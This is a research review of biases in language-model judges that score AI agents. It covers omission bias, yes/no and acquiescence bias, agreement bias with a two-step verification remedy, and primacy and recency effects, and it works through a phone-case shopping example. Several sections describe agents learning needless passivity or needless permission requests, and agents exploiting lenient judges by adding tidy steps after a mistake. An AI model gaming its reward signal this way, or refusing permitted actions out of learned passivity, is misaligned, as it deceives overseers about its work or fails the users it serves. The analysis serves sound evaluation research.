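If the deer's suffering should end, the consistent answers are "yes" in the action frame and "no" in the omission frame. If euthanasia is wrong, the consistent answers are the opposite. A model can be consistent under either view, so the test doesn't require a correct moral view. A model that answers "no" both times chooses inaction even though the two answers lead to opposite outcomes, and one that answers "yes" both times shows an action bias.

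### Omission bias in language models

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set a rule against the greater good, on topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine set self-interest against a group's interests, for instance during a drought.

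The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems and had a stronger omission bias in the moral dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues found this bias again in a second study with 474 people and in a third with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. For example, a model might advise staying in an unpleasant job that helps many people, mainly because staying changes nothing. A test with only questions where the altruistic option meant doing nothing would have made the models look extremely altruistic.

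The second study also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. In the Reddit dilemmas, the difference between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a fourth study, which looked for the source of the omission and yes-no biases. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had strong forms of both, but the pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chat tuning is therefore the likely source, at least in this model family. This is compatible with the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that biases depend mostly on pretraining, if tuning only makes existing biases visible. The chat version is the more relevant one here because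 developers usually use chat-tuned models as judges.

### The OMIT benchmark

Lee, Song and colleagues built a larger test called OMIT. They began with 680 ambiguous moral scenarios from an existing collection and had a language model rewrite them as mirrored pairs. Another model then answered each pair five times, each time as a supporter of a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The team kept the 218 pairs in which at least one supporter consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

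The tested models had no assigned moral theory and had to answer "yes" or "no" without explaining themselves:

| Model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
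| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both frames 25% of the time and action in both frames 25% of the time. The gap between the first two columns therefore distinguishes a preference for inaction from inconsistency, which the first column alone can't do. Gemma-3-12B chose inaction in both frames about sixty times as often as action in both. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest rate of inaction in both frames, and it chose action in both more than three times as often.

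In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model was less biased towards inaction. This matters for developers who use small judges to save money, as Yang and colleagues did. Some larger or newer models still had the bias. In a supplementary test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction in both frames in 17.9% of pairs and action in both in 0.5%, compared with 25.2% and 2.3% for GLM-4.6. But Grok 4.3 leaned slightly towards action (11.9% inaction, 14.7% action), as did GPT-4o (6.0% and 8.7%).

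These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas because the team selected scenarios likely to expose the bias. On average, the eight main models chose inaction in both frames in 30% of the selected pairs, compared with 17% in a random sample of all 657 usable pairs.

Another problem with OMIT is that "no" always means inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several older models tend to say "no" whatever the question means. Such a model would appear to have an omission bias even if it had no preference about acting. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found a strong bias towards the word "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which may explain part of that model's OMIT result. Testing this would require versions of the questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

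Even the labels on the options can reverse a result. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked Llama 2 which of two crashes a self-driving car should choose. When they labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model seemed to favour swerving over continuing straight. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all its apparent preferences. The model was small and old, but a test for omission bias should vary the labels as well as the default.

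### Prompts that shift the bias

Lee, Song and colleagues also tried four ways of asking for the answer. The average results for the eight models were:

| Prompt | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
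| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the mirrored version, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Both prompts that began by asking for a tentative answer made the omission bias worse, even though one told the model to imagine the reversal that the test measures. Lee, Song and colleagues suggest that an uncertain model chooses inaction too early and then uses its reasoning to defend that choice. The two prompts that asked for reasoning before any answer worked better.

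Part of the improvement was a shift towards action bias. Among 517 cases of double inaction, step-by-step reasoning made 270 consistent, left 174 unchanged and turned 73 into double action. For Gemma-3-12B, double inaction fell from 55% to 10%, but double action rose from 1% to 23%. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, stating a principle raised double inaction from 49% to 90%. A developer who copies one of these prompts into a judge would have to test it on that judge's model.

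### From the judge's weight to the agent's threshold

The consequences for training follow from a simple choice. Suppose acting gains 1 with probability p and otherwise does harm c, while doing nothing scores 0. The judge multiplies harm done by acting by a factor ω, which is 1 for an unbiased judge. The average score for acting is

p − (1 − p)·ωc

This is above zero, and the trained agent prefers to act, only when

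p > ωc / (1 + ωc)

If the possible harm is as large as the possible gain (c = 1), the agent needs a success probability above 0.5 to act when ω = 1, and above 0.75 when ω = 3. At a success probability of 0.6, acting brings an average gain of 0.2, but the judge with ω = 3 gives it an average score of −0.6, so the agent learns to do nothing.

An agent can become much more passive while its overall results worsen only moderately, so the lost opportunities may be hard to see in those results. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent trained with ω = 1 acts on half of its opportunities and one trained with ω = 3 acts on a quarter. But the second agent loses only a quarter of the total benefit, because it gives up the actions with the least to gain.

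The formula has the same form as the threshold for answering "I don't know" in the experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, with ωc in place of the penalty λ. Omission bias and loss aversion (which affects the agent's attitude to gambles) have the same effect here because doing nothing is harmless. Their effects differ when waiting also does harm. Suppose c is still 1 and waiting is certain to cause a harm of 0.5, for instance because a price rises. The agent should then act whenever p is above 0.25. A loss-averse judge with λ = 3 triples both harms, which raises the threshold to 0.375. A judge with an omission bias of ω = 3 triples only the harm done by acting, which raises it to 0.625. Omission bias therefore does the most harm when delay is harmful.

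The reward format limits how much of this bias reaches the agent. Under a success detector, a failed purchase scores no worse than no purchase, however heavily the judge weighs the harm. The bias can still change which attempts the detector accepts. For example, the detector might accept a purchase with the unwanted warranty more often when the shop had ticked the box. Omission bias can have a larger effect on graded scores and comparisons, because they can rank a failed action below an attempt in which the agent did nothing.

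All of this follows from an assumed value of ω, which the experiments on dilemmas don't provide for any judge. OMIT counts how often a model chooses inaction, not how much more weight it gives to harm done by acting. OMIT and the studies by Cheung and colleagues also tested models on moral dilemmas, not trajectories. A judge reads what another system did and often knows the result, which could weaken or strengthen its bias.

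A judge could also favour inaction because it misses omissions. When an agent ticks the warranty box, the log contains a click, but when it leaves an already ticked box alone, the judge has to detect the box in a screenshot and infer that the agent should have cleared it. This failure of perception would have the same effect on the agent's scores as a moral preference for inaction.

Some differences in how judges score action and inaction are legitimate. A developer may want an agent to hesitate before deleting a file, because the user can delete it later but may not be able to restore it. Deletion then does more harm, and the score can reflect this through a higher c. The difference is a bias only if it remains when the harm, the chance of undoing it and the agent's apparent intention are the same.

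### What a passive agent would do

Passivity would take different forms depending on what the agent can do instead of acting. An agent that has to keep producing steps might fill them with harmless ones, such as scrolling, reloading a page or rereading a product description. If the judge scores each step and gives these a 0, they score higher than a purchase whose average score is negative. A large share of steps that change nothing and reveal nothing new would be a warning sign of passivity.

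If the agent can end the attempt, it might stop early and report that it couldn't find a suitable phone case. Omission bias could cause this, but so could a small penalty at every step, which also rewards quitting. A per-step penalty would discourage long attempts even if every step is harmless, while omission bias would discourage risky steps even in short attempts.

An agent that can talk to its user might ask for permission before every click. Asking is sensible before an expensive or irreversible purchase but a nuisance before sorting a list by price. In training, a simulated user may answer immediately and always agree, so the agent loses nothing by asking. If the judge also blames the user for whatever the user approved, asking removes the penalty for harmful action. Needless requests would then become common, even though the agent still finishes its tasks.

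The checkout page can help distinguish passivity from ordinary caution. A cautious agent leaves the warranty box empty if it starts empty and clears it if the shop has already ticked it. A passive agent leaves the box alone in both cases. The two agents would seem equally careful if they were tested only with the empty box.

Passivity could also sustain itself during training. If the agent does nothing in every attempt at a task, GRPO has no differences between attempts to learn from. The agent would also rarely discover that its skills have improved enough to make an action it avoids safe. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this extreme passivity under their heaviest penalty, though that penalty did not come from a biased judge.

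### Rubrics that reward visible progress

Many rubrics instead encourage the agent to act. On the five-level scale from *RoboReward*, an attempt that changes nothing relevant to the goal gets a 1, the lowest score. A harmful attempt can't score lower, so the judge can't punish harmful action more than inaction. Any chance of visible progress gives acting a higher expected score, so an agent trained on such a rubric is more likely to become reckless than passive.

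The two pulls can meet when a developer adds a deduction for harm to a reward for progress. Suppose a failed attempt still earns a credit g because the agent visibly got somewhere. The threshold then becomes

p > (ωc − g) / (1 + ωc − g)

as long as ωc is larger than g. If it isn't, acting is better at any chance of success. With c = 1, ω = 1.5 and g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, exactly what an unbiased judge without progress credit would give. The omission bias and the credit cancel out.

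However, they cancel only for harms of that size. When the harm is 0.2, the credit outweighs the deduction and the agent would always act, although the right threshold is 0.17. When the harm is 4, the threshold is 0.85 instead of 0.8. The agent would therefore act too readily when the harm is small and be too reluctant to act when it is large. With a stronger omission bias of ω = 3, a credit of 0.5 only lowers the threshold for a harm of 1 from 0.75 to 0.71.

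Progress credit also doesn't help when the right choice is to do nothing. If the user's basket already contains the cheapest case and the shop will place the order automatically, the agent should wait. A judge that rewards visible progress may give a waiting agent a low score, while a judge with an omission bias may give it a high score for the wrong reason. Testing a judge only on tasks that require action would miss both errors.

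## Does the wording of the question decide whether success is declared?

A judge reads how the shopping agent bought the $6.99 phone case and is asked, "Did the agent succeed?" It wrongly answers "yes". The judge may tend to say "yes" to any question, which psychologists call acquiescence. It may favor the outcome that the question names, here success. Or it may approve flawed attempts however the question is worded, which is agreement bias.

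All three tendencies produce the same mistake, so this question can't tell them apart. Two more questions about the same failed attempt can:

| Judge | "Did the agent succeed?" | "Did the agent fail?" | "The agent did not succeed, correct?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says "yes" to everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows the outcome named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approves flawed attempts | Yes | No | No |

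The last question mentions success, but "yes" means that the agent failed. A judge that always says "yes" would therefore report failure, while one that always picks the outcome mentioned in the question would report success. Real judges only tend toward these answers, so a developer would need many attempts to see the pattern. Rewording the question can counter a bias toward "yes" or toward the mentioned outcome, but it does much less against agreement bias.

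### The pull of "yes" and "no"

In surveys of people, acquiescence shifts answers by an estimated 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* looked for the same tendency in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered about 7,600 questions on legal texts in English, German and Polish, each in five phrasings. The neutral phrasing offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". The other four asked only about the first label: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?"

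An acquiescent model would say "yes" to "Is this clause valid?" more often than it chose "valid" in the neutral phrasing. In English, all five models did the opposite. GPT-4o rejected the first label ("valid" in this example) for 1,265 of 3,394 questions in the neutral phrasing and for 2,145 in the yes-or-no phrasing. Across the five models, rejections rose by 31% to 203%.

The models seem to have leaned towards rejecting the statement in the question. The study concludes instead that they lean towards the word "no", whatever it means, because most of them also said "no" fairly often to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. But GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times in the neutral phrasing, so if it were consistent it would have said "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times. It said "no" only 1,476 times, and in English the other four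 models also said it less often than their neutral answers implied. The neutral phrasing also listed first the label that later became "yes", so a habit of picking the first option could explain part of the shift.

In German and Polish, changing the question's wording did not shift the models' judgments in a common direction. Llama 3.1 8B gave 190% more rejections with the yes-or-no question than with the neutral phrasing in English, but 29% fewer in Polish. A developer whose agent works in several languages would have to test the judge's question in each of them.

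A lean towards "no" can raise or lower a model's accuracy. On one set of contract questions, Mistral's model had wrongly assigned the first label in 48% of cases, and a phrasing that produced more "no" answers improved its accuracy. On another set, Llama 3.3 70B had made this mistake in only 2% of cases, and the same kind of phrasing reduced its accuracy. Similarly, a question that draws more "no" answers could help a judge that approves too often and harm one that is already strict.

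### The pull of the named outcome

Comparisons make it easier to see whether a model follows the term in the question, because the answer needn't be "yes" or "no". In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 short arithmetic problems about two people, such as how much time each spends on home maintenance. Six models judged whether the second person's amount was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. They varied the wording around each problem in 14 ways. Some versions asked directly whether someone spent "more", and others mentioned in passing that a person often spends more.

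For each of the answers "more", "less" and "equal", the team measured how often the models gave it when it was wrong. With neutral wording, the models rarely said "equal" by mistake. When the prompt contained the word "equal", the rate of this mistake rose as high as 94%. In most models, including "more" or "less" in the prompt also made the matching wrong answer more common. The wording affected GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 less than the smaller models, but a passing mention of "equal" still had a strong effect on them. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias, and free-form reasoning reduced it more than reasoning in a fixed format.

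These problems have definite answers, so the wording caused errors, not just a shift in preference. If judges of agents react the same way, asking "Is the new attempt better than the old one?" would favour the new attempt. Suppose two attempts are equally good, but the judge calls the new one better 60% of the time because of the question. A Bradley-Terry fit would then put the new attempt's reward above the old one's by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4. Choosing at random whether to ask if the new attempt is better or if the old one is better would turn this bias into random error.

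Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested the same effect on harder material. Nine open models answered questions about legal problems, personal finance and medical cases. In the multiple-choice version, models answered 55% to 62% of questions correctly when the wording listed the options without favouring any. When the question named the right option, accuracy rose to between 70% and 90%. Naming a wrong option lowered accuracy for seven of the nine models and raised it by a point or two for the other two.

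In the yes-or-no version, Kim and colleagues asked about each case in dozens of ways, with both plain and negated questions. On average, the models answered 52% to 61% of individual questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. No model answered every version correctly for any case. Most did better when the right answer was "yes" than when it was "no", which suggests a tendency to answer "yes".

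That seems to contradict the legal questionnaire, where the same Llama 3.1 8B leaned the other way in English. But the two experiments used different measures, texts and sampling settings. One compared each model with its own neutral answers, and the other compared accuracy on two kinds of question. Together they give no reason to assume that language models in general favor either word. Both also required immediate answers, so they provide little evidence about judges that reason first.

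The robotics questions in *Framing QA* test an agent instead of a judge. GPT-4.1 mini controlled a simulated household robot and received instructions worded to suggest either the right or the wrong reading of the task. It completed an average of 55% of the required steps with helpful wording, 52% with misleading wording and 56% with neutral wording. The gap between helpful and misleading wording grew to six points when a slanted premise and a slanted instruction appeared together. Misleading wording also made the robot revise its plan slightly more often. These small effects show that wording can influence what an agent does, but they don't show how it would affect a judge's score.

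### Approving flawed attempts

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on judges. The team named agreement bias and measured it on about 1,300 trajectories from VisualWebArena, a set of simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, and OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop applications. The agent on VisualWebArena had succeeded at 47% of its tasks and the agent on OSWorld at 22%. The team counts more than 13 model families across the whole study, and the main comparison has 14 judges built on models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta.

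Each judge received the task, the screenshots and the actions, and chose between "success", "partial success" and "failure". Only "success" counted as approval. The team used the benchmarks' own checking programs to decide which verdicts were right, after fixing errors in the programs for web tasks. The fixes raised those programs' agreement with human labels from 85% to 98% on a separate set of trajectories.

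GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of the real successes but caught only 40% of the failures. GPT-5, the best judge in the comparison, accepted 86% and caught 78%. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, caught 34% of the failures. By the earlier formula for yes-or-no errors, the remaining signal J is 0.36 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.64 for GPT-5. Every judge in the comparison approved more attempts than it should have, though none is newer than GPT-5, so current judges may do better.

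One of the team's examples closely resembles the phone case purchase. An agent is asked to buy the cheapest version of a product. It searches for the product, opens the first result and puts it in the basket without comparing prices, and it never checks out. The ordinary judge approves the attempt and writes a chain of reasoning to justify the verdict. In a more extreme case, a judge approved an answer that nothing in the trajectory supported.

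Model judges are known to favour their own text. This preference can't fully explain agreement bias, because judges from other model families approved the same agents' failures. The judges also worked from screenshots and recorded actions instead of the agent's own commentary.

Stronger agents seem harder to judge. Andrade and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, caught 63% of the failures of two weaker web agents but only 47% of those of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 28% of that agent's failures. This supports the earlier concern that a judge may miss more failures as the policy improves.

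### Different questions and repeated votes

Changing the question reduced agreement bias only a little, so rewording alone is unlikely to remove it. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, including numeric scales, lists of true-or-false statements, reworded labels and options in a different order. Verdicts leaned towards success under nearly all of them, and judges rarely chose "uncertain" when a template offered it.

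Adding a third label, "partial success", helped the judge catch failures. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failures with three labels but only 36% with just "success" and "failure", and it accepted 90% of successes either way. On the desktop tasks the gain was only two points. The judge probably uses the middle label for some failed attempts that it would otherwise label a success. A developer can offer "partial success" and still give it a reward of 0.

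Taking a majority vote among eight answers raised the share of web failures caught from 47% to 48% and lowered the share of desktop failures caught from 63% to 62%. Voting didn't help much because a single answer was right only 48% of the time on failed web attempts. If a judge approves a particular flawed attempt with probability 0.6 each time, a majority vote among nine independent answers gives a more stable verdict, but it wrongly approves the attempt with probability 0.73.

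Other common ways to improve the judge had mixed results. Letting it reason at length before its verdict raised the share of web failures it caught to 55%. A rubric written for these web tasks raised that share to 53% but also led the judge to reject more successes. Access to web search lowered the share to 44%.

### Describing success before judging

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two calls to the model:

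1. The judge receives the task and the first screenshot, but none of the agent's actions. It describes how people typically accomplish such a task.
2. The judge receives the whole trajectory together with its own description. It compares the two, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The prompt warns that parts of the description may not apply to this case.

For the phone case, the description might mention sorting by price, checking every page of results and completing the checkout. When the judge then reads the trajectory, it already has a reason to look for the step the agent missed, which was opening the second page.

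The order matters more than the extra text. When the judge had already seen the trajectory and wrote the description and the verdict in a single answer, it caught 49% of web failures, barely more than the usual 47%. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised this to 67%, and a prompt written specially for the first call raised it to 71%. The team thinks that a model that has already seen the trajectory describes a standard that the trajectory meets.

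All 14 judges caught more failures with this method. These are the results for six of them on the web and desktop tasks together:

| Judge | Successes accepted, before → after | Failures caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 44% → 54% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% |
| o4-mini | 88% → 86% | 71% → 82% |
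| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% |

A weaker model can write the description. Gemini 2.5 Flash still caught 69% of web failures when the smaller Flash-Lite wrote it. Combining descriptions from three different model families raised the figure to 76%.

The first column of figures shows the cost, which is that judges also reject more real successes. To see whether the trade is worthwhile, take 100 attempts at the web tasks, of which 47 succeed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. On these tasks it accepts 90% of successes and catches 47% of failures before the remedy, and 84% and 71% after it:

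| Out of 100 attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 42 | 39 |
| Successes rejected | 5 | 8 |
| Failures accepted | 28 | 15 |
| Share of accepted attempts that succeeded | 60% | 72% |

The judge accepts about three fewer successes and thirteen fewer failures. If a developer trains an agent to imitate accepted attempts, the share of examples that show the task done wrong falls from 40% to 28%. That is a clear improvement, but more than a quarter of the examples are still flawed.

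The benefit also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 10% of attempts succeed, as may happen early in training, then at the same error rates only 16% of accepted attempts are real successes without the remedy, and 24% with it. These figures are somewhat low, because judges tend to spot the failures of weak agents more easily.

Some of the extra rejections are debatable. An agent might buy the first search result without comparing prices, and that product might happen to be the cheapest. The checking program counts this as a success, while a judge given a description of the proper steps may reject it. The user has no reason to complain about a single purchase like this. But rewarding the shortcut in training would teach the agent to rely on luck, so the stricter verdict may be better there.

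Other rejections are wrong. In one task, the user would accept an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states. The agent had already given a correct answer but ran out of steps trying to meet that requirement.

### What stricter verdicts did for agents

Andrade and colleagues didn't train agents on these verdicts. They used the judges as supervisors during the task, so that a rejected agent received written feedback and could continue. The success rates were:

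| Setting | Agent alone | With ordinary judge | With two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot hanging a tool | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The first two rows are averages over three runs, while the robot results are less certain because they come from only 50 attempts per setting. The ordinary judge added little on the web because it had approved many of the failures and so gave no feedback on them. The two-step judge made the agent go back and finish. With the two-step judge, the web agent and judge together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times with the ordinary judge.

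In another experiment, the web agent repeated each task and kept notes on what had gone wrong. Its success rate soon stopped rising with the ordinary judge, but rose by up to 10 points with the two-step judge and by up to 21 with perfect verdicts from the checking program.

Wrong rejections did little harm in these experiments. On the web tasks, the two-step judge rejected a correct attempt in 7.4% of cases, but the agent usually repeated or confirmed its answer, and only 0.8% of cases turned from success to failure. In training, a rejected success gets a reward of 0 and the agent has no chance to respond, so wrong rejections would probably do more harm there than they did here.

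By the earlier arithmetic, the remedy should still help there. On the web tasks it raises J from 0.37 to 0.55, so the verdicts distinguish success from failure more reliably. It also reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections, which did less damage in the experiments with planted errors. It is still a prediction that agents trained on such verdicts would pick up fewer bad habits.

### Requiring a confident "yes"

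A simpler way to make a judge stricter is to raise the threshold for the probability of "yes", as Guo and colleagues did in *VLAW*. They used Qwen3-VL-4B to judge simulated robot attempts and noticed that it was too lenient when it answered "yes" or "no" directly. On 40 trajectories they labelled by hand, it accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes.

They then counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and the judge accepted substantially fewer failures. With only 40 trajectories, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the judge still rejected every success it had rejected before and may have rejected more.

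This tradeoff works well for *VLAW* because the simulator can easily generate 500 attempts per task, so losing some good ones matters little. But if a web agent trained with GRPO succeeds only once in a large group of attempts and the judge rejects that success, the agent learns nothing from the whole group.

Adjusting the threshold for declaring success is well suited to correcting a pull towards the word "yes". Suppose the wording of the question adds a fixed amount w to the log-odds of "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the judge gives to "yes". When the evidence is evenly balanced, an unbiased judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, while a judge with w = ln 4 (about 1.39) gives it 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cancels the effect of this wording exactly, for every attempt.

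The threshold can't help when the judge is as confident about failures as about successes. Andrade and colleagues asked a judge to state its confidence as a number, and 74% of web attempts scored in the top tenth of the scale, although only 47% had succeeded. They adjusted these scores using 605 trajectories with known outcomes, but the share of failures caught rose only from 37% to 40%. The judge had given many successful and failed attempts the same score, so no threshold could separate them.

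The share of "success" verdicts among eight answers was more informative. With a cut-off tuned on known outcomes, the judge caught 68% of failures instead of 41%, while it accepted 77% of successes instead of 92%. So repeated answers can help if the developer requires more than a simple majority. But this takes eight calls per attempt and hundreds of labelled trajectories. The two-step method needs neither, and it caught slightly more failures and accepted slightly more successes.

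### Why questionnaires and agent judges can disagree

A model could lean towards "no" in a questionnaire and still approve too many agents. Most of the judges that Andrade and colleagues tested chose a label or a number, so a preference for the word "no" was unlikely to affect them.

The tasks may also have opposite defaults. A model checking a contract for a particular kind of clause answers "no" unless it finds one, while a model judging an agent answers "success" unless it finds a flaw. Many flaws are missing steps, such as a page that the agent never opened, and these are easy to overlook. Relying on what is visible would then produce too many rejections in the contract task and too many approvals in the agent task. This would also explain why listing the expected steps first helps, but these experiments were not designed to test this explanation.

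Training on human feedback may also contribute. Andrade and colleagues suggest that it can lead models to confuse what is true with what pleases people. Cheung and colleagues found that chat tuning was also the likely source of a bias towards answering "no" in moral advice. The same stage of training could encourage both this bias and a tendency to approve finished work, because "no" is often the cautious answer to someone who asks whether to take a drastic step, and approval is the agreeable answer to someone who asks about finished work.

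If a judge leans towards "no" and also approves too readily, the wording of the question decides whether these tendencies offset or reinforce each other. They favour opposite answers to "Did the agent succeed?" But both favour answering "no" to "Did the agent fail?", so the judge approves even more failures. A developer who switches to this second question to make the judge stricter could get the opposite result.

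Asking both questions in separate calls is a useful check. If the agent gets a reward only when the judge answers "yes" to the question about success and "no" to the one about failure, a judge that says "yes" to everything can't approve anything. But a judge with agreement bias would still pass the $6.99 purchase, because it would give the same two answers that an accurate judge gives for a real success.

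## Does it matter where in a long trajectory a mistake occurs?

An agent buying a phone case might make forty clicks, one of which selects a case for the wrong phone. It could make this mistake in its first search, while comparing products halfway through, or on the checkout page. If the wrong case arrives every time, the harm is the same, and a judge should deduct the same number of points. If the judge detects the mistake more often at some steps than at others, training on its scores will remove some mistakes and leave others.

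People have related biases. After hearing a list of words, they recall the first and last words better than those in the middle, which psychologists call the primacy and recency effects. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch found that when people formed an impression of someone from a list of traits, they also gave more weight to the early ones.

Under the peak-end rule, as described in *Alignment in Time* (2026), people's rating of a past experience depends disproportionately on its most intense moment and its end. Its length counts for little. A simple version of the rule averages the peak and the end. If the pain in each of three minutes of treatment is 2, 8 and 7, the remembered pain is (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. Adding a fourth minute with a pain of 4 increases the total pain but lowers the remembered pain to (8 + 4)/2 = 6. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) cites the original studies,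 including "When more pain is preferred to less" (1993) by Kahneman and colleagues.

A judge that followed this rule would score a trajectory mainly by its worst step and its final screen, so an agent could recover points after a bad mistake by adding a few tidy steps. No published study seems to have tested whether language models rate episodes this way. *Alignment in Time* applies the rule to long agent runs by spending extra computation on their worst moments and their endings, but it relies on evidence about people. The existing evidence about models concerns primacy and recency.

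### Why models lose the middle

Language models often answer questions less accurately when the relevant information is near the middle of a long input, a problem known as "lost in the middle". An early experiment in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) gave lists of 20 facts to models from the Pythia family. All of them showed a primacy effect, but only some showed a recency effect.

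Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, looked for the cause by training small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to output the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to output only the last one to seven words, so it always had to output the last word but only occasionally the seventh from the end.

Models trained on running span showed a recency effect, as the task required. Models trained on free recall got nearly every word right but tended to start with the first word on the list. Two sizes of GPT-2 trained on both tasks together had high accuracy at both ends of the list and lower accuracy in the middle. A larger Llama model, with one billion parameters, still recalled almost everything, though it began its answers from either end. The pattern also appeared when the models had to fill in missing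 parts of a sequence, which is closer to ordinary pretraining.

Primacy is harder to explain than recency, because free recall requires every word equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to causal attention, which lets a model use only the current token and earlier ones. The first word on the list is available while the model reads all 63 later words, but the sixtieth is available for only four. To test this explanation, they trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, showed strong primacy, but T5, which reads the list in both directions, did not. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

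The team also studied attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that attract much of the model's attention despite carrying little meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the primacy effect and made free recall worse across the whole list, but it had little effect on running span. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local damage.

These experiments show that training demands and causal attention can produce the pattern, but a list of nouns is much simpler than a trajectory. The weaker effect in the larger model suggests that a judge from 2026 might easily find a single fact anywhere in its input, but weighing many pieces of information may be harder. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models received new documents at each turn of a conversation and wrote summaries with citations. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to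 the newest documents, compared with 8% for documents from turns two and three.

### Good traits first or last

Remembering a step is different from deciding how much it should count. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) tested how much weight models give to information by adapting Asch's experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote 200 pairs of job candidate descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair listed the same three good traits and three bad ones, but one began with the good traits and the other with the bad.

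When the models had to choose between the two candidates, GPT-4o chose the one with the good traits first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini chose each equally often, and Claude refused to choose. The models then rated each candidate separately on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Higher rating with good traits first | Higher rating with good traits last | Equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
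| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

When the ratings differed, all three models more often favoured the candidate whose good traits came last, a recency effect that is the opposite of what Asch found in people. GPT-4o's bias changed direction between the two formats, so a developer who switches from comparisons to separate scores could reverse a judge's bias. All three models are now old, and they had to answer without reasoning.

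The order of an agent's actions often matters, unlike the order in which someone's traits are listed. An agent that selects the wrong phone case and corrects this before paying deserves a better score than one that replaces the right case with the wrong one. A judge that gives more weight to the end may be responding to the result. A fair test has to change when the mistake occurs while keeping its consequences the same, including whether the agent repairs it.

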